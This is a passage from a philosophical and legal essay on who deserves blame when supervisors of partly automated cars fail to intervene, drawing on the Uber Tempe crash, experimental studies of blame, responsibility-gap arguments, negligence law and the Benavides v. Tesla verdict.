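That partial excuse has some merit, though. Adam Caplinger, an Uber operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he didn't remember. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he told Wired. People may have much less control over how long they look at a phone than over whether they pick it up. Caplinger and another operator who lost his job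 over a photo said they wouldn't have taken the pictures if a second person had still been in the car.

We also shouldn't judge Vasquez's conduct solely by Herzberg's death. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nobody was hurt. Just before the crash she looked down for about five seconds. If blame depends on the risk a person takes, she deserves more of it for the longer look, and operators who looked away but were never caught may deserve as much as she does. Endangerment is an offence of putting people at risk, so her plea fits this view better than the original charge did, though the lawyers may have agreed to it for other reasons.

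If her lawyers are right about the work phone, and Uber expected operators to read messages on the road, Uber would deserve much of the blame for her glance. If Uber didn't expect this, she still chose to look at a screen when she should have been watching the road. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide which account was true.

### A wandering mind instead of a phone

Suppose her phone had been in her bag, and she had spent those same five seconds facing the road but thinking about something else. The car would still have hit Herzberg.

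It is now much harder to find an earlier choice to blame her for. She didn't choose to let her mind wander. When she chose to come to work and switch on the system, she could foresee that her mind would wander at some point, but there was nothing wrong with doing the job Uber paid her to do.

Tracing would still work if she had felt her attention fading and carried on. The woman on the motorway may be in this position if she noticed she was drowsy as she passed the service stations. Uber's operators could stop too. According to Wired, managers let them take breaks when they needed to, and a memo from February 2018 reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

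But an operator might not notice that she was drifting, and Uber's schedule wouldn't have helped her much. Uber recommended a 20-minute break after every two and a half hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half. Since vigilance drops mostly in the first half hour, an operator could follow the schedule exactly and still do most of her watching after her vigilance had dropped.

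Someone who still wants to blame her can reject the usual tracing view. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that this view defines control too narrowly and that we should look instead at what a person had the capacity to do. Vargas's later work with Murray on vigilance takes a similar approach. On this approach, an operator whose mind wandered is to blame if she was capable of noticing Herzberg at the time, whether or not she had made an earlier mistake. But it then matters how reliably people can notice such hazards after watching a car drive itself for 19 minutes.

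I'd expect most people to blame the daydreamer far less than someone watching a show, and tracing explains why they would be right to.

### Does agreeing to the job make it fair?

Agreeing to do something doesn't make a person able to do it, even though Uber could point out that Vasquez accepted the job knowing it consisted of watching the road. At most, we can blame someone for making a promise she couldn't keep. The conditions for tracing then apply to the promise, so we have to ask whether she was free to refuse and could have known that she would fail.

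Uber paid its operators about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, a middle-class wage in the area. It gave them at least three weeks of training, including practice on a closed course with motorised dummies that moved like pedestrians. It also warned them about phones and hung up a poster of a driver looking at one, with the words "It Can Wait". This makes it fair to expect more of Vasquez than of an ordinary passenger. Training can make people better at spotting pedestrians, and good pay gives them a reason to put up with boredom, but it can't keep them fully alert for a whole shift.

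Uber was also in a poor position to warn her about this. The NTSB found that the company "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency". A driver who is told only not to use her phone doesn't learn that her attention is likely to fade even if she obeys.

It was also hard for Vasquez to refuse. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that the job seemed like "a bit of a big break for her". It gave her stability after years of turmoil, and she was careful not to put it at risk. When she began training, the job put two people in each car. She could have resigned when Uber cut this to one, but that is a lot to ask of someone who has just found a good job, especially as some operators heard that the change was due to better technology. Miller was in a stronger position to object and did, but Vasquez still went out alone five days later.

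Her agreement does make it fair to hold her to the parts of the job she could do, such as keeping her phone out of reach, keeping her hands ready and saying when she was tired. So it is fair to blame her for watching a show, but not for a lapse that almost anyone in her seat would have had.

A car owner who clicks "I agree" on a screen telling him to watch the road at all times has usually had no training and gets no pay, and he may not have read what he agreed to. His click is very weak evidence that he knows how badly people monitor machines. But he is much freer to refuse than Vasquez was, because he can drive the car himself and lose only a convenience, whereas she would have lost her income. So if he notices that his attention keeps drifting, he has little excuse for leaving the system on.

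A person who takes a dangerous job can accept a risk to herself, but not on behalf of everyone else on the road. Herzberg hadn't agreed to that risk, and an operator's promise to stay alert could protect her only if the operator could keep it.

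## Who should answer when the supervisor could not have intervened?

A driver who had no chance to stop, and who made no earlier mistake, has a good defence against blame. But the man in the van may be in hospital. Somebody has to pay for his treatment, and he will want to know why a car drove into him in daylight.

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) discusses three ways of dealing with crashes like this. The manufacturer could take responsibility, users could have a duty to watch the road and intervene, or users could have no such duty but bear the cost anyway. The paper is about cars that drive at least as safely as the average person. The woman's car can't do that without her, but most of the argument also applies to her.

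### When a duty to intervene is fair

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as long as it saves lives. If automated cars cut accidents by 15%, and drivers who watch the road and step in would cut deaths by another 15%, then drivers seem morally obliged to watch. But the duty covers only dangers that a driver could reasonably anticipate and react to in time. It also serves no purpose if supervised cars turn out to be no safer than unsupervised ones. This could happen as the cars improve, because a driver who grabs the wheel when nothing is wrong can cause a crash.

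They doubt that people could keep watch over a very safe car. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would need 97 years to cover that distance, so the supervisor of an even safer car would probably never see the kind of event she was watching for. Today's partly automated cars need help far more often than this, so it is more reasonable to ask their drivers to watch.

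Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think the state wrongs a driver by blaming her for failing to intervene if people typically can't do so in time. They borrow an argument from Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch's work on the moral limits of criminal law. When the state convicts someone, it tells the public that she did something wrong, so it "should get it right". If it says that a driver's inattention killed somebody when she had no real chance to prevent the death, it tells a damaging falsehood about her. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of defamation and think the state's authority makes it especially bad.

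This is a further reason to care about "blame implies can", since the driver has a complaint even if the court doesn't fine her. A court could try to avoid the problem by declaring that its verdict doesn't imply fault. People might believe that about a parking ticket, but hardly anyone would believe it about a conviction for causing a death.

But a duty to watch can save lives without giving every driver a real chance to prevent a crash. Suppose a manufacturer's cars fail dangerously 300 times in a year and their drivers catch 100 of the failures. The duty is clearly worth having, but the other 200 drivers couldn't necessarily have prevented their crashes. Some were looking at their phones, and others saw the obstacle too late to brake. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin allow for this, because they would excuse a driver if the average driver had no real chance "either in the particular case at hand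 or in principle". So a manufacturer can't justify blaming the woman on the motorway by showing that supervision prevents crashes overall.

### Sharing the cost

Their alternative is based on the risk that anyone who uses a car imposes on other people, even if the car drives itself well. They don't think this makes users blameworthy, but they think users should bear the costs of the practice. Since users of automated cars all impose roughly the same risk, they should all contribute through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend partly on how far they travel. If one car in 100,000 causes a million-dollar crash each year, each owner would pay $10 a year.

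Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin compare this with holding the person whose car crashed responsible for the whole accident. In their example, she would face a million-dollar bill and the blame for someone's injuries, although she did only what the other 99,999 owners did. They admit that we treat ordinary drivers in much the same way. Most of us have taken our eyes off the road, but we mainly condemn the people who happened to hit somebody.

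Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this practice is a mistake, and that Thomas Nagel's defence of moral luck doesn't justify it. Nagel held that a driver who is entirely without fault has nothing to reproach himself for if a child runs under his wheels. But a slightly careless driver has a great deal to reproach himself for if he kills the child, though he would have had only a little if nobody had been there. They reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because driving is itself a risk and often an unnecessary one. So either luck makes every driver who kills someone seriously guilty, or there is a point at which a tiny extra fault makes luck matter enormously. They find both conclusions absurd.

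A defender of Nagel could say that luck adds blame in proportion to the fault, so a tiny fault brings only a little extra blame. That seems more plausible, but it wouldn't justify placing the burden on a supervisor who couldn't have intervened, because her fault, if any, is close to zero.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would have users pay rather than the manufacturer because they worry that a company that had to pay for every crash might stop developing cars that would save lives. They would still hold it liable for knowingly selling a car with a serious defect, and they want it to bear some responsibility for crashes so that it keeps improving its cars. But if the manufacturer had to pay for the million-dollar crash, it could raise its prices by enough to collect $10 a year from each owner. Users would share the cost either way, and making the manufacturer pay would also give it a reason to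 prevent the crash.

### Where people put the blame

Most people don't share the blame out so evenly. Beckers and colleagues told 250 people with driving licences about Robyn, whose car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Robyn was:

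- paying full attention to the road
- choosing a podcast on the car's screen
- reading news articles on the screen
- wondering what to have for dinner
- lost in a daydream about a holiday

On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how aware the driver, Robyn, was, whether Robyn could take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer were. They understood that distraction made Robyn less able to take over. But people who rated Robyn as less able didn't hold Robyn less responsible or shift responsibility to the manufacturer. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for Robyn, and about 65 points lower for the car.

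It also made no significant difference whether Robyn had chosen to watch a show on the screen or had merely started daydreaming. Participants often pointed out that the driver had chosen to use a partly automated car, or that the manual tells drivers to supervise it. Only a few mentioned that people are easily distracted and react slowly, and those few held Robyn less responsible. Most participants had little or no experience of such cars, and nobody had told them how badly people monitor machines. They might have answered differently if they had known.

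These participants had not necessarily rejected "blame implies can". The researchers asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately left the word open to legal, causal and moral readings. A participant could give Robyn 90 out of 100 because watching the road was Robyn's job. Also, no version described Robyn as unable to take over, whereas the story of Walter's car accident made his inability explicit. People may accept the principle without considering a wandering mind an inability.

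In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) described a car that kills a pedestrian while a person and a machine share control, with one driving and the other supposed to correct mistakes. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both did, participants blamed the person more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies and 11 points in a later one that used realistic newspaper articles. But when the researchers repeated the newspaper study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the difference shrank to less than 3 points.

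So the tendency to blame the person more may be quite weak. The same experiments give stronger evidence that people blame the machine less when it has a human supervisor. In the second study, participants gave a car that killed a pedestrian while driving by itself about 76 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility. They gave it about 60 when it made the same mistake and a person on standby also failed to act.

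Later research is mixed on whether people blame machines more than humans. In experiments by Peng Liu and colleagues, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants judged crashes caused by the automation more harshly than crashes caused by a human driver. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people consider how difficult a situation was, but blame automated vehicles more than human drivers whatever the difficulty. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame*, asked 628 people about humans and machines that act independently of each other, and found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on which of them was the machine.

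*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about a bank employee whose two-member team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The stories gave no reason to suspect one member more than the other. Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a human. The researchers attribute this to participants' belief that an AI is less free to act differently.

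These results are easier to reconcile if we separate machines that act alone from machines that work with a person. People are quite ready to blame a machine that fails by itself, but when someone is working with it or supervising it, they often blame that person instead, perhaps just because she is there.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this as a metaphor for the human operator who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, though the operator protects the system rather than the people in it. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers that has hosted her work, operators can end up taking the blame "accidentally or intentionally".

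Elish's evidence comes from well-known accidents and how the media covered them. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor core partly melted. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. After both accidents, many people focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

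A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and the operators Elish describes did make mistakes. But people who make mistakes can still absorb more of the blame than they should, which is all her claim requires. Porter and colleagues describe the Tempe crash this way, although they think the safety operator was certainly negligent. They report similar worries about doctors and soldiers who work with AI.

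Experimental evidence supports Elish on cases in which the operator couldn't have helped. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if she lacked the time or ability to do so. They also found that people want a manual mode even when it costs more and the automatic mode works better. A buyer may therefore pay extra for manual controls that she can't use in an emergency and that lead others to blame her afterwards.

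Blame can also shift to people because the law can't hold an AI at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents such as a data loss among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again. The jurors could have moved the AI's whole share to the company, leaving the user and the victim no worse off. But in between 27% and 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, they moved some of that blame to the user or the victim.

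### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the supervisor couldn't have intervened and nobody can punish a machine, perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for machines because they can predict and control what the machines do. When a machine learns from experience, he argued, it may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted, so neither its operator nor its manufacturer has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

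Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon decides to attack soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned everyone that it could make bad choices, the officer who sent it out didn't control its choice, and it makes no sense to punish the weapon. Sparrow thought armies may fight wars only if somebody can be held responsible for deaths like these, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

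Sceptics reply that there are usually plenty of people to hold responsible, because people decide to build, sell and use these machines. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to the philosopher Sven Nyholm, describes two crashes from 2016. After one of its cars hit a bus, Google accepted part of the responsibility. After the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, Tesla emphasised that its customers must take "control and responsibility". But both companies promised to update their software to help their cars handle similar situations better. It is reasonable to ask why a company that can make such an update after a crash didn't make it earlier.

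The University of Virginia's *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"* suggests asking what we can reasonably demand of people in each role. Manufacturers should test their cars in the situations drivers are likely to meet, and explain the cars' limits. Public authorities should maintain the roads, and may share responsibility for a crash if the lane markings have worn away. Drivers should use the cars only within those limits. This is a sensible way to begin because it doesn't start with the person nearest the crash.

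I think the sceptics are right about most crashes involving supervised cars. The manufacturer can often know that its cars sometimes miss stopped vehicles and that some drivers will fail to notice in time, even if it couldn't have known that a particular car would miss a particular van. It can even estimate how many drivers will fail, while a driver has no idea when it will happen to her. Matthias's argument works best when even the general kind of failure is unforeseeable, but driving into a stopped vehicle is a foreseeable kind.

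There may still be crashes for which nobody deserves blame, because the company tested its car thoroughly, warned its customers honestly and had good reason to think the car would save lives. That would be sad, but we accept that nobody is to blame when a healthy tree falls on someone in a storm. Blaming the supervisor just because she was there would be much worse than blaming nobody.

### Owing an account without deserving blame

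Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Hardly anyone would blame him, but Williams said a decent driver would feel "agent-regret", a sorrow that includes wishing his own actions hadn't contributed to the death.

Maximilian Kiener thinks the driver has an obligation as well as a feeling. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) and related work, he argues that other people can fairly ask the driver to account for the child's death, even though the driver is not at fault. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because in law an offence is strict if a person can commit it without intention, recklessness or negligence. In a summary of his research, he suggests that the idea could help with the responsibility gap.

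An obvious objection is that the driver has nothing to answer for. According to the philosopher David Shoemaker, a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. The lorry driver had no such opportunity, because he couldn't have known that the child was about to run out. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that he had an earlier opportunity. He could have had his brakes checked and kept his speed down near houses, and the reason for such precautions is that children sometimes run into the road. This condition is weaker than the one for tracing, which requires us to show that the earlier choice was wrong. A person can be strictly answerable even if she took every precaution she should have.

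Baum and colleagues developed their account for people who set limits in advance for AI agents, but it also applies to the motorway case. The van's driver may ask the woman how long she had been driving, what she was looking at, and whether she knew that the car could miss a stopped vehicle. She can reply with a justification, which shows that she did nothing wrong, or with an excuse, which admits a failure but shows that it would be unfair to blame her. She is open to blame only if she can offer neither. If she can truthfully say that she took a break half an hour earlier, was watching the road and first saw the van 100 metres ahead, her answer is complete.

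The manufacturer has to answer as well. Baum and colleagues deny that giving one person more responsibility leaves less for everyone else. If the woman drove sensibly and the car's software was faulty, she and the company each owe a full account, and the company can't shorten its own by pointing out that she was behind the wheel.

An important difference between a duty to explain and blame is that a good explanation should end the matter. The woman couldn't stop the car in time, but she can describe what she did beforehand and what she saw, so "ought implies can" doesn't excuse her from explaining.

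In practice, it may be hard to separate asking someone for an explanation from blaming her. Someone who has to explain her actions after a serious crash may well feel accused, and many of the people listening will resemble Beckers and colleagues' participants, whose judgments were not changed by how little the driver could do. It helps if the people asking for the explanation have no power to punish. The safety investigators at Tempe, for example, who had no such power, described both the operator's failings and the company's in the same report.

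Another problem is that almost anyone can be said to have had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. A clerk who has to approve 300 of a program's decisions a day, for example, could have resigned. Baum and colleagues limit answerability to harms that a person's role requires her to guard against, but the clerk's employer may have written her role, and could make her answerable for every mistake the program makes. She would then be a moral crumple zone. We can avoid this by adding Porter and colleagues' condition that a role is properly assigned only if the person can fulfil it. The clerk would then have to explain how she did her job, and her employer would have to explain why it gave her so little time.

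With that condition, strict answerability seems fairer than blame. It still depends on luck, because the man whose mind wandered on an empty road doesn't have to explain himself. But having to explain yourself because of bad luck is easier to accept than a conviction or a million-dollar bill. All users of automated cars can share the cost of a crash, but the woman has to explain it herself, because only she knows what she was doing when the van came into view. Baum and colleagues leave open who should compensate the victim, so their proposal works well with a shared insurance fund.

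### Would excusing supervisors make them careless?

If supervisors know that "I couldn't have stopped it" will excuse them, some of them may stop trying. The excuse is also easy to abuse. A driver who was reading her messages can claim that the van appeared too suddenly for her to react, and it may be hard to prove her wrong. A rule that the supervisor is always to blame would avoid both problems.

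But the excuse covers only what she couldn't do. She is still to blame for picking up her phone, and the threat of blame may persuade her to leave it in her bag. The threat does much less to prevent a lapse she doesn't notice. It might persuade her to use the system less, which would reduce the risk to others, but an insurance charge for each mile would do the same without falsely blaming her. As for invented excuses, many cars now record what their drivers do, and a driver who owes an account of the crash has to do more than say she was helpless.

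Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI blocked up to five of them as unsafe. People with only one action left felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. This suggests that people feel less responsible when they have less control, which gives some support to the worry about carelessness. But the people with one action left also made the best decisions, since that action was the right one, and participants' comments showed that they stayed engaged with the task.

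Participants answered the questionnaire about responsibility just after a final flight on which every available action led to a crash. So the people who had several options felt responsible even though they couldn't have prevented the crash they had just gone through. Nyilasy and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to imagine being the bank employee. These participants took 7 to 10 points more responsibility for the mistake when their teammate was an AI, though they could easily have blamed it. Neither experiment tested what happens when people know in advance that others will excuse them, and accepting responsibility in the imagined bank had no real consequences. Still, the results don't suggest that people are eager to hand their responsibility to a machine.

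Harsh blame can also make supervision worse. When someone wrongly intervened, participants in Awad and Levine's first two studies blamed that person about 60 points more than the driver who had been acting correctly. A supervisor who isn't sure whether the machine has made a mistake therefore has a good reason to leave it alone. Awad and Levine worry that people may even learn to drive in ways that put the blame on the machine if they crash.

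Careless manufacturers are at least as worrying as careless supervisors, because a company has less reason to fix its cars when it can rely on customers to take the blame. According to Awad and Levine, American car makers before the 1960s were largely free from liability when people inside a car were hurt in a crash, because everyone blamed the driver. They began to build cars that protected their occupants only when new laws forced them to. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with manufacturers again when a person and a machine both make mistakes. Faas and colleagues add that designers may be tempted to give supervisors "pseudo-choices", which make a person look responsible without giving her any real control.

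Penalising carelessness is also a more sensible way to encourage supervisors to be careful than penalising crashes. Uber could have done this by checking its recordings. An operator who expects a small penalty whenever she picks up her phone probably has more reason to leave it alone than one who will go to prison only if she kills somebody, which is unlikely to happen.

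## How do courts and traffic laws judge a driver who failed to take over?

Lawyers have their own versions of "ought implies can". The Roman jurist Celsus wrote that nobody is obliged to do the impossible (*impossibilium nulla obligatio est*), and English judges have long used a similar maxim, that the law does not compel the impossible (*lex non cogit ad impossibilia*). Courts mostly use these maxims to release people from particular duties. In 1863, for example, an English court excused the owners of a music hall from an agreement to hire it out for concerts because the hall had burned down before the first one. The owners almost certainly could not have used this excuse if they had started the fire themselves.

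The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further in *The Morality of Law* (1964) and argued that rules demanding the impossible fail as law. He imagined a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex makes it a crime to cough, sneeze or faint in his presence, and gives people he summons ten seconds to report to the throne instead of ten days. Fuller thought law exists to guide people's conduct by rules, and nobody can follow rules like these.

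A driver who has half a second to brake is, like Rex's subjects, required to do the impossible. But Fuller's argument is about whole legal systems. One impossible rule in an otherwise sensible traffic code is a bad rule, and courts can still enforce it, as they did against the drunk man Duff discusses, whom the police had carried to the highway. Fuller also admitted that there is no sharp line between the impossible and the very difficult, and most supervisors' tasks fall in the unclear area between them.

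Fuller was less troubled by strict liability, under which people must pay for harm they cause even if they weren't at fault. A company that uses explosives, for example, may have to pay for damage that no amount of care would have prevented. Fuller thought this was more like an extra charge for running a dangerous business than an order to do the impossible. The insurance fund that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want for automated cars is similar.

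### The reasonable driver

Most lawsuits after ordinary car crashes are about negligence, which depends on fault. But courts measure fault by what a reasonable person would have done, and that reasonable person may be more capable than the driver being sued.

The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove stacked his hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The hay caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment and shouldn't have to pay for not being very intelligent. The judges refused to make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence.

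Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court judge, defended this approach in *The Common Law* (1881). He wrote that if a man is born hasty and awkward, the courts of Heaven may make allowances for him, but his neighbours suffer just as much from his accidents. An English court took the same approach in 1971 with a learner driver who hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The court held her to the standard of a competent driver, even though she was doing her best.

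The reasonable person still needs time to react, though. If the van came into view 100 metres ahead of the woman on the motorway, she can call an expert to testify about how long drivers take to respond, and a court could well find that a reasonable driver would have hit it too. So negligence law can judge the last few seconds before a crash quite fairly.

It is less clear how a court would treat her fading attention. Two English cases support different answers. In one, a lorry driver drove along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. A psychologist testified that long, monotonous journeys can put drivers into a state he called "driving without awareness", in which they keep steering but hardly respond to what is in front of them. The jury acquitted the driver. The Attorney General then asked the Court of Appeal whether this state could be a defence,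 and in 1993 the court ruled that it couldn't, because a driver's control in this state is reduced but not completely lost.

In the other case, decided in 1997, a lorry driver crashed into a shop because his blood sugar had fallen so low that his brain wasn't working properly. He didn't know he had a medical condition. The shop's owners sued his employer and lost, because the Court of Appeal compared him with a competent driver who was equally unaware of the condition.

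Like the second driver, the woman on the motorway may not have noticed that anything was wrong with her. But everybody's attention fades, and the manual told her to stay alert, so a court would probably treat her more like the first driver. She could argue that if almost anyone's attention would have faded, a reasonable person's would have too, but "reasonable" doesn't mean "average". In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, even though few other tugs had them either. Still, the owners could easily have bought radios, while the driver had no comparable way to keep her attention steady for three hours.

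### Hart's two questions

The reasonable-person standard is easier to accept when an insurer pays damages than when a driver goes to prison. H. L. A. Hart, in essays collected in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), argued that it is unfair to punish people unless they had the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. This condition is close to Vranas's ability and opportunity, but it is more demanding because the opportunity must be fair. A driver with 1.6 seconds to brake had some opportunity, since a few very quick people might have braked in time, but hardly a fair one.

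Hart thought a court should therefore ask two questions before punishing someone for negligence. Did she fail to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? And could she have taken them with her own capacities? The court in *Vaughan v. Menlove* asked only the first question.

The second question doesn't excuse everyone who wasn't thinking. Hart's example is a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets about an approaching train. He never chose to endanger anybody, but his memory was normal and nothing stopped him from using it, so Hart saw no reason to say that he couldn't help forgetting. A supervisor who watches a television show is like the signalman. A supervisor who stays at her post but whose mind wanders is harder to judge by Hart's test, because the job itself wears down the capacity she needs.

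Jeremy Bentham had defended excuses on other grounds. He thought it pointless to punish people who couldn't have obeyed the law, because the threat couldn't have influenced them. Hart pointed out that punishing them might still frighten other people into being more careful, and would deny those others the hope of escaping with a false excuse. So if we think it wrong to punish a driver who had no chance to stop, our reason must be fairness to her, and that reason applies even if punishing her would make the roads safer.

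A more practical objection came from the social scientist Barbara Wootton, who doubted that a court can ever know whether someone could have acted differently. She proposed that courts find out who did the harmful act and then decide what would prevent another one. Hart replied that people would then lose much of their control over their own lives, since the state could step in after a pure accident. Wootton's doubt is serious for lapses of attention, which leave no trace, but it is weaker for cars that record their speed, what their sensors detected and when the driver last touched the wheel.

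### The crash in Key Largo

A record like that became evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was near his home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, like the one in the car on the motorway. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

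McGee could hardly claim he had been unable to stop. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), and that nothing had prevented him from acting. At his speed, he had 11 seconds before reaching it, so even the slow responder in dense traffic would have stopped with room to spare.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it didn't brake or warn McGee about any of them. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert. By then the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, less than its braking distance, so McGee couldn't have stopped in time even if he had braked as soon as the alert appeared.

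The two sides dispute why the car didn't brake. McGee had been pressing the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph that Autopilot allowed on that road. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he did this. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator, while the plaintiffs argued that the relevant safety features were still working.

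McGee's record of ignoring Autopilot's warnings is even more revealing. Autopilot checked that drivers were attentive by sensing whether they were turning the wheel slightly. If a driver ignored several warnings, it shut down for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park, and used Autopilot again a couple of minutes later. On his last drive, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second.

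This record counts against both McGee and Tesla. McGee had very clear warning that he was bad at supervising the car, so tracing gives a strong case that he was at fault even before he reached for the phone. But Tesla had the same information. According to Bloom's order, Tesla recorded his misuse but didn't give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla later began suspending drivers for a week, as one of the plaintiffs' experts said it should have done with McGee.

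### Can the maker be liable if the driver could have stopped?

Tesla asked Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Even the plaintiffs' experts agreed that an attentive driver would have avoided the crash, and that in the last five seconds McGee was in a better position than Tesla to do so. They also conceded that he might have dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot.

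Bloom refused, because an injury can have more than one legal cause and each only has to be substantial. The plaintiffs had enough evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road. At least two other manufacturers had already limited where drivers could use their systems.

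So Tesla's liability didn't depend on showing that McGee was helpless. Under Florida law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A manufacturer doesn't have to make its product foolproof. But it can't ignore what its customers are likely to do just because they could do better. (The test resembles tracing, applied to a company, since what matters is a choice that Tesla's engineers made long before anyone dropped a phone.)

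Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn McGee, because everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash, and that a jury had to decide whether that danger was obvious. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly called the cars safer than human drivers. McGee knew that he was responsible for the car, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

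McGee's testimony shows a gap in many instructions to supervisors. A driver can know that her job is to watch the road without knowing what will happen if she looks away. A driver who believes she has a competent copilot will look away more readily than one who believes that only she will stop for a parked car.

### What 67% means

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Reports of the damages vary: Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives $329 million, while most other accounts give $243 million. The figures are consistent. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, and Tesla had to pay 33% of it, or $42.6 million. According to CBT News, $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against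 Tesla alone:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

The jury was comparing faults, so the split doesn't mean that McGee had two thirds of the power to prevent the crash. Nobody disputed that he was able to look at the road. We also can't tell how the jurors arrived at 33% for Tesla. They may have thought that Autopilot had made McGee careless, that the car should have warned him when it detected the Tahoe, or that Tesla shouldn't have let him use Autopilot there.

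We can therefore learn little from the verdict about a driver who was watching and had no time to react. If a jury found that such a driver wasn't negligent, it would presumably assign her no share of the fault, and the manufacturer of a defective car could have to pay all of the compensation instead of a third. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a manufacturer pays less when the driver is given more of the fault, so it has a good reason to insist that the driver could have intervened. Answerability, as Baum and colleagues describe it, doesn't have to be divided into shares.

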